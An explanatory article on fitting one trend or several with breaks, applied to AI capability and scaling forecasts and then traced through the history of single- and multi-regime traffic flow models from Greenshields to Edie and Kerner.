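# Single-Regime and Multi-Regime Fits for AI Scaling and Capability Trends

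## What it means to fit one trend or several

Most quantitative forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are extrapolations. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence behind such forecasts, describes the usual method as selecting an indicator of progress, estimating how fast it changes, and solving for a date. The second step is a trend fit, in which the forecaster adjusts the parameters of a formula until its curve is as close as possible to the recorded points.

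A record of the best AI system at each date may have a few dozen entries at most. If, for example, a new training method arrived partway through and the later points seem to climb faster, a forecaster may suspect that the trend changed and must decide whether to keep the older points in the fit. If the trend didn't change, dropping the older half makes the standard error of the slope almost three times as large, assuming evenly spaced points and steady noise. If it did change, keeping the older points biases the estimate toward the old rate of progress.

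Traffic engineers have argued over the same choice since the 1930s, when Greenshields fitted one line to data from both free-flowing and congested traffic. Edie later fitted two curves with a jump between them. Roads and AI models have little else in common, so the analogy may fail in places.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a benchmark as a standardised test, usually with a numerical score, for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. Training compute is the total computation used to develop a model. A model's loss is its average error in predicting text; lower is better. Reasoning models, which OpenAI first released in September 2024, learn largely through reinforcement learning (training by reward) to work through a problem at length before answering. Their arrival is the leading candidate for a change of trend.

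### Regimes and breaks

A regime is a range of conditions, or a period, in which one relation between the variables holds. A single-regime fit uses one formula with one set of parameters for all the data. A multi-regime fit uses different formulas or parameters for different ranges or periods, and a break is the point where one regime ends and the next begins. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) reviews an econometric framework in which a model with *m* breaks has *m* + 1 regimes. The analyst estimates the break dates by least squares, choosing the dates that give the smallest total squared error. Some parameters may stay the same across regimes, and constraining them to do so can make the other estimates more precise.

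A single-regime fit can be curved. A parabola that bends upward throughout is still one formula with one set of parameters. So when recent points climb faster than old ones, a forecaster could explain this with either a break in the trend or a single curve that has been steepening all along.

Breaks come in two forms. In a level shift the curve jumps; in a slope change its rate of change alters. Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, use an equation from public health research that keeps them apart:

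$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 (t - T) D_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here *T* is the time of the break, and *D* is 0 before it and 1 after it. The starting level is β₀ and the original slope β₁. The level shift is β₂, the slope change is β₃, and ε is random error. Suppose a score starts at 100, rises by 10 points a year, and meets a break in year 3:

| | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 10 | Reaches 200 in year |
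|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 130 | 140 | 200 | 10.0 |
| Level shift of 5 points | 135 | 145 | 205 | 9.5 |
| Slope change of 5 points a year | 130 | 145 | 235 | 7.7 |
| Both | 135 | 150 | 240 | 7.3 |

The level shift brings every later milestone forward by six months, while the slope change opens a gap that keeps growing, so it matters far more to a long-range forecast. The two are easy to confuse early on because both give a score of 145 in year 4.

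Even when the date of a break is known, estimates of its size depend on the statistical method. Turner and colleagues used six methods to reanalyse 190 published series, mostly of health policies and practices with a recorded starting date. Two methods gave different results on statistical significance in 4% to 25% of cases, depending on the pair. People forecasting AI trends usually have to estimate the date as well.

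An AI trend can combine a level shift with a change in slope. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a capability scale estimated from many benchmarks. Each line used only models that set a record for their kind. On 12 September 2024 the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at about 132.6, a level shift of nearly 5 points. The reasoning line rose 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line rose 6. The lines overlap in time until February 2025 because the regimes are kinds of model, and both kinds were still setting records.

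### Logarithmic scales and doubling times

Many AI quantities grow by multiplication. If something doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown from its starting value *y*₀ to

$$y(t) = y_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log_2 y(t) = \log_2 y_0 + \frac{t}{d}.$$

The second equation describes a straight line in *t* with slope 1/*d*, so exponential growth looks straight on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios.

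A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows each year by a factor of 2 to the power 12/*d*. A doubling time of 7 months gives about 3.3-fold growth a year, and one of 4 months gives 8-fold. Over two years, growth is about 11-fold in the first case and 64-fold in the second, so a three-month disagreement about doubling time is large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that training compute for leading models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, which means it has doubled about every 4.6 to 6 months.

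On a logarithmic scale, a level shift multiplies the quantity by a constant factor, and a slope change is a change in doubling time. The choice of scale can create a break or remove one. On a linear scale, exponential growth looks flat for years and then turns sharply upward. Two straight lines fitted to that curve will show a break near the turn, even though the doubling time never changed.

Forecasters therefore try to pick a scale on which steady progress forms a straight line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses the logarithm of the time horizon, the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the time-horizon estimates. An exponential curve fitted to the logged values means double-exponential growth in the time horizon itself, a much stronger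 claim than exponential growth.

Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's loss or score to its size, data or training compute. They often need logarithms on both axes to plot as straight lines. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) gives the common form for loss, *l*(*N*) ∝ *N*^(−α), where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model. On logarithmic axes, this line has slope −α. If α were 0.1, every tenfold increase in size would cut the loss by about a fifth, whatever the starting size.

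### Judging the more flexible curve

Forecasters often first notice a poor fit in the residuals, the gaps between the points and the fitted curve. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts on their judgement about experiments, fitted a straight line on a logarithmic scale to one of its measures. The early and late points lay above the line and those in between lay below it. Slow growth followed by fast growth would leave this pattern, but so would a smoothly steepening curve. *TasteVal* reports separate lines before and after a break on 11 December 2025. The best candidate break for a second measure fell on the same day, but chance could plausibly have produced it, so *TasteVal* kept the single line.

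A two-segment line will nearly always fit past data better than a single line, even if the points are one straight line plus noise, so a closer fit alone doesn't show that the trend has a break. The single line is a special case of the two-segment line, with the level shift and slope change both set to zero. Least squares searches over every setting, including that one, so the two-segment fit can never be worse on past data. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum post about whether METR's record contains a break, raised this objection, saying that one can always use the extra parameter to hit the last point exactly.

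The post's author had an answer, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges for each parameter:

$$\mathrm{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln \hat{L}$$

Here *n* is the number of points, *k* the number of parameters, and L̂ the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting parameters. With normally distributed errors, the second term equals *n* ln(RSS/*n*) plus a constant, where RSS is the sum of squared residuals. A lower BIC is better, and an extra parameter lowers it only if it reduces the second term by more than ln *n*.

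Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applies this to 17 record-setting models on the ECI. The single line has two parameters. Two segments that must meet at the break have four: a starting level, two slopes and the break date. The two extra parameters add 2 ln 17, or about 5.67, to the BIC. The BIC still fell from 50.4 to 47.0, which implies that the sum of squared residuals shrank by around 40%.

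Epoch AI translates the drop of 3.4 into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning that the data are 5.7 times as probable under the two-segment model as under a single line. Another commenter on the METR post suggested starting from subjective odds, for instance 4 to 1 in favour of a single line, and updating from there. Applying the Bayes factor to those odds gives 1.4 to 1 in favour of the break, or a probability of 59%. With so few data points, the result still depends heavily on the prior, and starting from even odds would give 85%.

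The date of the break is less certain than its existence. When Epoch AI resampled the record 2,000 times, the two-segment model had the best BIC in about 80% of the samples, but the 90% interval for the break ran from March 2023 to August 2024. The analysis also did not include a smooth exponential among the candidate models. *Model selection*, a textbook chapter, explains that BIC will pick the true model if that model is among the candidates and there is enough data. The record has only 17 points, and the true model may not be among the candidates.

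An out-of-sample test, which fits a curve to earlier data and scores its predictions of later data, comes closer to measuring what a forecaster wants to know. Fitting noise in the earlier data does not improve the score, because the noise does not repeat. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested eight curves this way, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to at least four or five early points, predicted all the later ones, then added one observation and repeated the process. The main score was the error over the next six months, a horizon chosen in advance.

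Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on three of four measures, though several smoothly steepening curves also did well on each of the three. A single straight line predicted best on the fourth, an index built from a coding test called WeirdML V2. That index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break in its trend would be hard to detect.

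The analysts chose the candidate curves in 2026, when they already knew that reasoning models had arrived. A forecaster in mid-2024 had no reasoning models to fit a second line to. The winning result is therefore good evidence about which curve to use once a new regime has begun, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted that regime.

This matters most outside the range of the data. Interpolation estimates a value between observed points, and even a wrong formula can do it tolerably well because the points on both sides constrain the curve. Extrapolation estimates a value past the last point, where there are no data to constrain the curve. In Epoch AI's September 2026 fit to reasoning models, the 90% prediction interval widens from about 6 ECI points in August 2025, near the middle of the data, to 8 at the last fitted date in June 2026 and 10 at the end of 2026. These intervals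 include error in the fitted line and scatter around it, but not the risk that another break ends the current regime.

### Three kinds of horizontal axis

Traffic density, the number of vehicles on a given length of road, rises and falls on the same road every working day. An engineer who doubts that a break in the trend is real can collect more data on both sides of it the next day, and most of the predictions anyone needs are interpolations.

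Researchers choose how much compute to use, so they can train a series of models at selected sizes, keep the method fixed, and add runs near a suspected break. They usually want predictions about models larger than any yet trained, which requires extrapolation, but a developer can check a prediction by paying to train the larger model.

History can't be rerun, so each regime leaves only one record, and that record is shortest for the newest regime, which the forecaster needs most. Calendar time is also only a proxy for spending, hardware, data and algorithms, which drive progress and all change together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, extends a trend of 0.55 of its capability units a year to project a gain of about 1.65 units by October 2028. It calls this naive because the extrapolation ignores the drivers of the trend. Progress might slow, or AI systems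 might speed it up by contributing to AI research. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, consider a slowdown, a steady pace and a dramatic acceleration all plausible before 2030.

The same data can show one regime when plotted against one variable and two when plotted against another. Suppose a score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and developers start increasing compute tenfold every year instead of every two years. The scores lie on a single line when plotted against compute on a log scale, but when plotted against the date, their slope changes from 5 points a year to 10. A forecaster with only the scores and dates would be right to fit two trends, but would not know that future scores depend on how fast compute grows.

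## Greenshields and the single-curve models of traffic

Traffic engineers describe a stream of vehicles with three quantities. Density, *k*, is the number of vehicles on each kilometre of road. Speed, *v*, is their average speed, and flow, *q*, is the number that pass a fixed point in an hour. If every kilometre holds 20 vehicles and they all travel at 90 km/h, a column 90 km long passes an observer in an hour, and it contains 1,800 vehicles. In general,

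$$q = kv.$$

This is arithmetic and holds for any steady stream. To make predictions with it, an engineer also has to know how speed depends on density. TU Delft's *Fundamental diagrams*, a chapter for engineering students, gives the usual reason to expect such a relation: drivers in the same average conditions behave alike on average, so at a given speed they keep about the same distance from the vehicle ahead. Engineers call the relation between density, speed and flow the fundamental diagram. They can plot any two of the three quantities and derive the third. The relation changes with the road, the drivers and the weather, and it isn't a law of physics.

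### One line through all traffic

In 1935 the American engineer Bruce Greenshields proposed that speed falls in a straight line as density rises:

$$v = v_f\left(1 - \frac{k}{k_j}\right)$$

Here *v_f* is the free-flow speed, at which people drive on an almost empty road, and *k_j* is the jam density, at which traffic stands still. Multiplying both sides by *k* gives the flow, which is a parabola:

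$$q = v_f k - \frac{v_f}{k_j}k^2$$

Flow is zero on an empty road and in a complete jam. It peaks at half the jam density, where the slope, *v_f*(1 − 2*k*/*k_j*), is zero. Speed there is half the free-flow speed, so the largest possible flow, or capacity, is *v_f k_j*/4.

For example, a road might have a free-flow speed of 100 km/h. Cerritos College's *Traffic Stream Models* suggests allowing 25 feet (7.6 metres) of road for each stopped vehicle, for a jam density of about 130 vehicles per kilometre in one lane.

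| Density (vehicles/km) | Speed (km/h) | Flow (vehicles/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 20 | 84.6 | 1,692 |
| 65 | 50 | 3,250 |
| 110 | 15.4 | 1,692 |
| 130 | 0 | 0 |

The same flow occurs at densities of 20 and 110, so you can't tell from a count of passing vehicles alone whether a road is clear or jammed.

Both inputs were reasonable, but the capacity is much too high. TU Delft cites the American *Highway Capacity Manual*, which in 2000 put the capacity of a motorway lane under ideal conditions at 2,400 vehicles an hour. The peak also comes at the wrong density. Alizadeh's lecture slides, *Fundamental diagrams*, put the observed peak at 25 to 40 vehicles per kilometre and report that drivers keep up their free-flow speed until density reaches about 15, whereas on Greenshields's line speed falls as soon as density rises above zero.

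### The data behind the line

Greenshields had already measured how drivers space themselves. For *The Photographic Method of Studying Traffic Behavior*, an earlier paper, he studied about 6,000 film frames showing 794 vehicles, choosing only those whose speed the vehicle in front seemed to control. The average spacing in feet, from the centre of one vehicle to the centre of the next, came to

$$S = 21 + 1.1V$$

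with *V* in miles per hour. A mile has 5,280 feet, so density in vehicles per mile is 5,280/(21 + 1.1*V*). Plotted against density, speed then follows a curve and not a straight line. Flow keeps rising with speed toward a ceiling of 4,800 vehicles an hour and never turns down. The formula covers only drivers who are following someone, which in the terms used here makes it a fit to one regime. The 1935 line covered free-flowing traffic as well.

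The evidence for that line was much thinner. Hall's review chapter, *Traffic Stream Characteristics*, describes the data in the 1935 paper as half a dozen points clustered near free-flow speed and a single congested one. The clustered points came from traffic in one direction on a two-lane road on Labor Day 1934. Greenshields averaged vehicles in groups of 100 and began a new group at every tenth vehicle, so consecutive groups shared 90 vehicles. He then averaged the groups within bands of flow and plotted the results.

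The congested point came from a road with a different width and pavement, observed on a different day. It combined 51 of the overlapping groups. If those groups were consecutive, they contained only 600 distinct vehicles.

Greenshields defended the method by arguing that two accurate points are enough to draw a straight line, which is true, but they can't test whether the relation is straight. With nothing between the cluster and the congested point, a curve or a pair of lines would have fitted just as well. According to *Traffic Flow Theory*, a survey of the field, Greenshields flattened the line on his own graph at low densities, where speed should hardly change, but his equation leaves this out.

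### Why engineers kept it

Hall estimates that Greenshields's model dominated the field for more than 50 years. The 1965 *Highway Capacity Manual* printed his parabola even though data elsewhere in the manual didn't match it. The 1985 edition kept a broadened version, and the 1994 revision finally replaced it with a curve on which speed stays flat until flow reaches half to two-thirds of capacity. Greenshields's result came from one lane of holiday traffic, and other engineers applied it to freeways, which he had never studied.

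The model appealed partly because its line needs only two numbers. Free-flow speed is easy to measure in light traffic, and jam density follows roughly from the length of a car. The line also gives sensible values at both ends, with a finite speed on an empty road and zero speed in a jam. Studies that seemed to confirm the model tended to have the same gap in their data as the original. Hall points to measurements from the Merritt Parkway in Connecticut, published in 1957, which fit a straight line very well but included few observations near capacity.

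Greenshields's model was also mathematically convenient. In 1955 Lighthill and Whitham published a theory that treats traffic as a fluid, and whose main assumption is that flow depends on density alone. The slope of the flow curve, *dq*/*dk*, is then the speed at which a disturbance, such as the edge of a patch of braking, travels along the road. Greenshields's parabola has a slope everywhere, given by a simple formula. Theorists still begin with his model. *Spatial-Temporal Nonlocal Traffic Dynamics* (2026), for example, sets out the classical fluid theory with Greenshields's line and one alternative before extending the theory.

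The slope formula is convenient but can be wrong. At jam density it gives −*v_f*, so in the example above, the signal that a jam has started to clear would travel backward through the queue at 100 km/h. Alizadeh fits a later model to field data and gets a corresponding speed of 20 km/h.

### Three other single curves

Later engineers kept the idea of one formula but changed its shape. Greenberg proposed a logarithm in 1959, and Underwood an exponential in 1961. In 1967 Drake, Schofer and May added a bell-shaped curve, usually called the Northwestern model, in a study that compared seven candidates. Each has two parameters:

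| Model | Speed | Capacity | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenshields | *v_f*(1 − *k*/*k_j*) | *v_f k_j*/4 | Speed falls too early in light traffic |
| Greenberg | *v_m* ln(*k_j*/*k*) | *v_m k_j*/*e* | Speed is infinite on an empty road |
| Underwood | *v_f* exp(−*k*/*k*₀) | *v_f k*₀/*e* | Speed never reaches zero |
| Northwestern | *v_f* exp(−½(*k*/*k*₀)²) | *v_f k*₀/√*e* | Speed never reaches zero |

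Here *v_m* is the speed at capacity, *k*₀ is the density at capacity, and *e* is about 2.718. The capacities again come from multiplying speed by density and finding where the slope of the product is zero. In the Northwestern curve, speed stays nearly constant at low densities, as it does in real traffic, and then falls.

Greenberg's evidence also had problems. He used two data sets, the Merritt Parkway data and one from the Lincoln Tunnel in New York, where drivers couldn't change lanes. For the tunnel, he sorted individual vehicles by speed and averaged the gaps within each class, so, as Hall points out, the vehicles averaged into a single data point may never have been on the road together.

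How much does the choice of formula matter? Suppose an engineer has just two observations, a speed of 100 km/h at 10 vehicles per kilometre and a speed of 25 km/h at 60. Every one of the four curves can pass exactly through both:

| Model | Free-flow speed (km/h) | Capacity (vehicles/h) | Jam density (vehicles/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenshields | 115 | 2,204 | 77 |
| Greenberg | infinite | 1,679 | 109 |
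| Underwood | 132 | 1,751 | none |
| Northwestern | 104 | 2,242 | none |

All four models fit the data with zero error, yet the highest capacity estimate is a third above the lowest. The capacities differ because there are no observations in the middle of the range, and the free-flow speeds and jam densities differ because they lie outside the range. A jam density of 77 vehicles per kilometre would leave 13 metres for each stationary vehicle.

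The same faults appear in real data. Ceder and May, in *Further Evaluation of Single- and Two-Regime Traffic Flow Models*, examined 32 sets of measurements from American freeways, a highway in Virginia, a New York tunnel and a German autobahn. They found that Greenshields's model usually gives far too low a jam density, and Underwood's model usually gives far too high a free-flow speed. None of the classic curves was clearly better than the others.

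*On the Fundamental Diagram for Freeway Traffic* (2023) fits two of the curves to a much larger data set, 47,815 observations collected over a year by detectors at 76 stations on Georgia State Route 400. The best-fitting Underwood curve has a free-flow speed of 126.6 km/h and an implied capacity of about 2,440 vehicles an hour, at a density of 52 vehicles per km. The Northwestern curve has a free-flow speed of 107.1 km/h and an implied capacity of about 2,270, at a density of 35. Alizadeh's fits to a year of observations from Georgia use a free-flow speed of 106 km/h and a capacity of 2,400, both set to match the data. By that standard, Underwood's curve has about the right capacity but reaches it at too high a density, and its free-flow speed is about 20 km/h too high. The Northwestern curve is close on speed and about 5% low on capacity.

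Greenshields's line does worst when it has to match both ends of the Georgia data. With a free-flow speed of 106 km/h and Alizadeh's jam density of 167, it gives a capacity of over 4,400, which is too high. Fitting the line to the bulk of the observations instead tends to make the capacity too low. Hall reports that the line fitted to data from a Chicago expressway fell well short of the largest flows.

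The ranking of the curves also depends on the traffic. On the Georgia road, the Northwestern curve has the smallest error of the four. *Developing Fundamental Diagrams for Urban Air Mobility Traffic Based on Physical Experiments* (2025) fits the same four formulas to small aircraft over cities and finds that Underwood's curve fits best and Greenshields's line worst.

### Better estimates and the case for one curve

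Some of the error that people blame on single curves comes from the way they fit them. Underwood's formula turns into a straight line when one takes logarithms,

$$\ln v = \ln v_f - \frac{k}{k_0},$$

and the Northwestern formula does the same with *k*² in place of *k*. Engineers therefore often run an ordinary linear regression on ln *v* and convert the answer back, as *Feasibility of Estimating Macroscopic Fundamental Diagrams in Iran Traffic Network* (2024) does. The conversion introduces a bias, because the average of a set of logarithms isn't the logarithm of the average. For speeds of 3, 4 and 5, the mean is 4, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 3.915. The regression also weighs errors by proportion, so missing by 5 km/h counts for much more in a queue than on an open road.

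*On the Fundamental Diagram for Freeway Traffic* avoids the logarithm by trying pairs of parameter values in steps of 0.1 and keeping the pair with the smallest mean squared error in speed. On the Georgia data, this cuts the error of Underwood's curve from 59.5 to 50.4 and that of the Northwestern curve from 44.3 to 25.9. Some improvement was guaranteed, because the search minimises the same error used to judge the fit, and neither curve was tested out of sample. A regression on logarithms would also be the right choice for someone who cared about proportional errors. Still, the Northwestern formula's squared error fell by about 40% with no added parameter, so anyone who had rejected the formula because of the 44.3 would have been judging it by a poor fit.

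The paper then calculates the lowest error any curve could achieve by choosing the best-fitting speed at each density, provided that speed never rises with density. This ideal curve has a mean squared error of 19.36, which gives a root-mean-square error of 4.4 km/h, compared with 5.1 km/h for the corrected Northwestern curve and 7.1 km/h for Underwood's. A multi-regime fit could beat this limit only if speed rose with density somewhere or the model allowed two speeds at the same density. Otherwise, extra regimes can reduce the average error of the best two-parameter curve by at most 0.7 km/h, and I know of no stronger argument for using a single regime.

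A single curve can also take on a third parameter. Newell's model of 1961 has one for how quickly speed rises as the gap between vehicles opens up:

$$v = v_f\left(1 - \exp\left[-\frac{\lambda}{v_f}\left(\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k_j}\right)\right]\right)$$

Speed approaches *v_f* as the road empties and reaches zero at jam density, so the curve is correct at both ends. With the same end points that gave Greenshields's model a capacity above 4,400, and Alizadeh's value of 1.25 per second for λ, the capacity is about 2,380. Flow still peaks at too high a density, about 47.

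Ceder and May had tried a similar remedy on their 32 data sets, using a family of curves with two adjustable exponents:

$$v^{1-m} = v_f^{1-m}\left[1 - \left(\frac{k}{k_j}\right)^{\ell-1}\right]$$

Setting *m* = 0 and *ℓ* = 2 gives Greenshields's line. The curves with the smallest average error were all unacceptable, most often because their jam densities were enormous. Ceder and May then allowed errors up to 10% above the minimum to get a plausible jam density, free-flow speed and maximum flow. A single curve met every condition in 24 of the 32 cases. Seven of the selected curves missed the maximum flow, the number a road designer most needs.

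Average error can hide this kind of failure. About 86% of the Georgia observations have densities below 20, so a curve can fit congested traffic badly and still have a low average error. The corrected Northwestern curve fits better than the old estimate at densities below 60 and above 140, where 98% of the observations lie, but not in between. Ceder and May guarded against this by drawing equal numbers of observations from each density band. *Unraveling stochastic fundamental diagrams considering empirical knowledge* (2024), a review of the field, repeats an earlier finding that none of the early single curves fits reasonably well across the whole range, and gives this as the reason researchers began fitting separate equations to separate parts of it.

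## Edie's two-regime model and the dispute over the discontinuity

Leslie Edie, an engineer at the Port of New York Authority, proposed an early model of this kind in 1961. Edie used Underwood's exponential curve for light traffic and Greenberg's logarithmic one for dense traffic, since each fails where the other works:

$$v = \begin{cases} v_f \, e^{-k/k_0} & \text{in uncongested traffic} \\ v_m \ln(k_j/k) & \text{in congested traffic} \end{cases}$$

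Edie (1961), in *Car-Following and Steady-State Theory for Noncongested Traffic*, hoped to describe the "sudden change of state" when free-flowing traffic slows to a crawl, and the reverse change. Gerlough and Huber (1975), in a Transportation Research Board report on traffic flow theory, give a reason to expect two relations. Most observations of very dense traffic show cars pulling away from a jam, and Forbes had earlier found that cars move and accelerate differently after congestion has slowed them.

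### The jump in the fitted curves

The two formulas do not require a jump. The exponential gives a speed of *v_f*/*e* at density *k*₀, and the logarithm gives a speed of *v_m* at density *k_j*/*e*. If the two densities are equal and the two speeds are equal, the curves meet at capacity with the same slope.

In Edie's fit, however, the uncongested curve was *v* = 46 exp(−*k*/90) in miles and hours, which gives a peak flow of 1,523 vehicles an hour. The congested curve was *v* = 14.5 ln(250/*k*), which gives a peak of 1,334. The peaks come at almost the same density, 90 and 92 vehicles per mile, but the congested peak is 12% lower, so the jump came from the data rather than the theory.

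Adolf May's textbook *Traffic Flow Fundamentals* (1990) gives a fit that engineers often use to illustrate the model:

$$v = \begin{cases} 54.9 \, e^{-k/163.9} & k \le 50 \\ 26.8 \ln(162.5/k) & k > 50 \end{cases}$$

The table extends both curves past the break, so that you can compare them at the same density.

| Density (vehicles/mile) | Uncongested curve: speed (mph) | Flow (vehicles/h) | Congested curve: speed (mph) | Flow (vehicles/h) |
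|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45.7 | 1,371 | 45.3 | 1,358 |
| 40 | 43.0 | 1,720 | 37.6 | 1,503 |
| 50 | 40.5 | 2,023 | 31.6 | 1,579 |
| 60 | 38.1 | 2,284 | 26.7 | 1,602 |

At 50 vehicles per mile (31 per km), speed drops by about 9 mph and flow by 444 vehicles an hour, or 22%. Flow on the uncongested curve is still rising steeply there and would not peak until a density of 164, so the position of the break determines the road's capacity. With the same two curves, a break at 40 would give a capacity of 1,720 vehicles an hour, and a break at 60 would give 2,284. An engineer who moved the break would also refit the curves, but the sensitivity is worrying in a model whose main attraction is its accuracy near capacity.

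The jump is also hard to remove. Switching between the curves where they cross, at about 29 vehicles per mile, would make the model continuous. But it would lower the maximum flow to 1,602, because the model would never use the part of the uncongested curve that reaches 2,000.

### The Chicago comparison

In 1967, Drake, Schofer and May compared Edie's model with six others, in the study that introduced the Northwestern curve. They recorded 1,224 one-minute observations in the middle lane of Chicago's Eisenhower Expressway, 800 metres upstream of a bottleneck. The bottleneck's capacity was only slightly below that of the road leading into it, so the site had both heavy free-flowing traffic and queues. They sampled the observations evenly across densities, as Ceder and May later did.

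Of the seven candidates, the Greenshields, Greenberg, Underwood and Northwestern models were single curves. The other three were Edie's model and two models built from straight lines. May's textbook gives these fits for the multi-regime models, and the jumps and capacities follow from the formulas.

| Model | Speed (mph) | Largest jump in speed (mph) | Capacity (vehicles/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edie | as above | 8.9 | 2,023 |
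| Two-regime linear | 60.9 − 0.515*k* up to 65; 40 − 0.265*k* above | 4.7 | 1,800 |
| Three-regime linear | 50 − 0.098*k* up to 40; 81.4 − 0.913*k* from 40 to 65; 40 − 0.265*k* above | 1.2 | 1,843 |

In the three-regime model, the jump almost disappears because a steep middle line covers the fall in speed from 45 mph to 22 mph. The same data can therefore support either a sudden drop or a fast but continuous decline, depending on how many regimes the analyst allows.

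The statistics did not settle which model was right. Edie's had the lowest standard error of the seven but the second-lowest *R*², the share of variation that a model explains. This can happen if analysts calculate *R*² separately for each segment, since a short segment has less variation to explain. Drake and colleagues admitted that the tests had little power to decide between the models and that they had relied mostly on intuition. They preferred Edie's model for its estimates of quantities such as capacity. Cerritos College's *Flow Density Models* describes it as the only model that did not fit poorly at capacity.

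Edie's model does well there because its uncongested curve doesn't have to reach the congested data. A single curve must start bending down early, and small errors in speed become large errors in flow. At 50 vehicles per mile, a speed that is 4 mph too low makes the flow 200 vehicles per hour too low. The University of Idaho's *Speed-Flow-Density Relationships* cites Duncan on the same problem. He found that calculating density from speed and flow, fitting speed against density and converting the result back produces a curve that doesn't fit the original speeds and flows very well. Minor changes to the speed-density curve can cause major changes in the speed-flow curve.

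Drake and colleagues used that three-step method and calculated density from the ordinary average of vehicle speeds at the detector. This average is too high for this purpose because fast vehicles pass a detector more often than their share of the vehicles on the road, so the resulting densities are too low. The error is largest in congestion, where speeds vary most. In one-minute data, the TU Delft researchers Knoop, Hoogendoorn and van Zuylen estimated a jam density of 158 vehicles per kilometre with the ordinary average and 107 with the correct one. An engineer fitting a separate congested curve could mistake part of that error for a feature of the road.

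Ceder and May later tried two-regime models on 45 data sets. The average error was 2.9 mph in congested traffic and 3.7 mph in free-flowing traffic, compared with 3.8 mph for single curves over the whole range. The split gave a plausible jam density in 44 of the 45 cases, but it didn't produce more models with an acceptable maximum flow, the one criterion on which Edie's model had done best in Chicago. Ceder and May fitted their free-flow curves to observations up to a density of 60, which may have included some congested traffic.

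They also ran something close to an out-of-sample test, using the first 32 data sets to predict which exponents would fit 13 new ones from Los Angeles. All the single curves for the freeway stations fell in the predicted range, as did the free-flow curves at seven of the 11 stations. But the test checked the shape of the curves, not their errors in predicting speed or flow, so it can't show which approach is better. When May and his students calibrated two-regime models on several days at one site, different days needed quite different parameters, which suggests that a model fitted to one day's traffic may predict the next day's poorly.

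Ceder and May picked their break, a range of 50 to 60 vehicles per mile, by inspecting the plots. According to *Revisiting the empirical fundamental relationship of traffic flow for highways* (2021), most modellers have set breaks by judgement, which can substantially affect accuracy. *Novel Approach for Calibrating Freeway Highway Multi-Regimes Fundamental Diagram* (2020) instead uses Bayesian methods to estimate the breaks from the data, for models with two and three regimes. This is an improvement, but methods that estimate where a break lies usually assume that one exists. A smooth curve can also mark a threshold. *A Comparative Study of Parametric Regression Models to Detect Breakpoint* (2020) compares two-regime models with a single S-shaped curve that has a parameter for the boundary between free flow and congestion.

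### Capacity drop and hysteresis

The main physical argument for a jump is capacity drop. TU Delft explains that traffic building up gradually from free flow can reach a higher maximum flow than traffic leaving a queue. A road therefore has two capacities, one before a queue forms and one after.

A model by Wu shows how a small change in driving could cause this. Suppose vehicles in a platoon travel at 80 km/h (22.2 metres a second), and each takes up 6.7 metres of road when stationary. Before congestion, drivers leave a gap of 1.2 seconds, so each vehicle needs 22.2 × 1.2 + 6.7 = 33.3 metres. That makes 30 vehicles per kilometre and a flow of 2,400 an hour. After congestion, drivers leave 1.6 seconds, so each vehicle needs 42.2 metres. At the same speed, density falls to 23.7 vehicles per kilometre and flow to 1,895 an hour, a 21% drop in capacity.

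The two regimes in Wu's model overlap. On a road with two lanes in each direction, a density of 27 vehicles per kilometre can mean 83 km/h in free flow or 68 km/h in congestion, depending on whether a queue has already formed. Edie's formula gives only one speed at each density, so the whole change must occur at a single density. Because it allows two speeds at one density, a model like Wu's could also do better than the theoretical limit for single curves.

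In Wu's example, the road can carry 2,300 vehicles per lane per hour until something causes a queue. If demand stays at 2,300, the queue then grows by about 405 vehicles per lane every hour, and it can't shrink until demand falls below 1,895.

Such dependence on history, where the path into congestion differs from the path out, is called hysteresis. Treiterer and Myers observed it in 1974 by photographing a platoon of vehicles from the air as it slowed and then sped up again. At the same density, the vehicles moved at different speeds when slowing than when speeding up.

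Toronto researchers found a related pattern in 1986 by joining consecutive five-minute observations with lines. On one day, traffic became congested at a flow clearly below the maximum. On all four days they plotted, it returned to free flow without passing through capacity. Averaging could have produced the points that lay between the two branches, but later work with 30-second data found similar points. The University of Idaho extract calls this strong evidence that traffic can cross between branches without going around the capacity point, and adds that none of the earlier curves suggests this.

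These traces support a sudden change in the state of traffic, but such a change doesn't require a gap in the curve, because traffic can jump between distant points on a continuous curve. In Lighthill and Whitham's 1955 fluid theory, traffic makes this kind of jump at the back of a queue, where vehicles brake from free-flow speed within a short distance.

Boris Kerner went further than Edie with a three-phase theory, which divides traffic into free flow and two congested phases, synchronized flow and wide moving jams. In synchronized flow, vehicles in different lanes slow to similar speeds, usually behind a fixed bottleneck. A wide moving jam travels upstream at a steady speed and passes through any bottleneck. Kerner holds that synchronized flow doesn't follow a curve, because a range of flows is possible at the same density. In his theory, breakdown is partly random and can happen over a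 range of flows, so a road has no single capacity.

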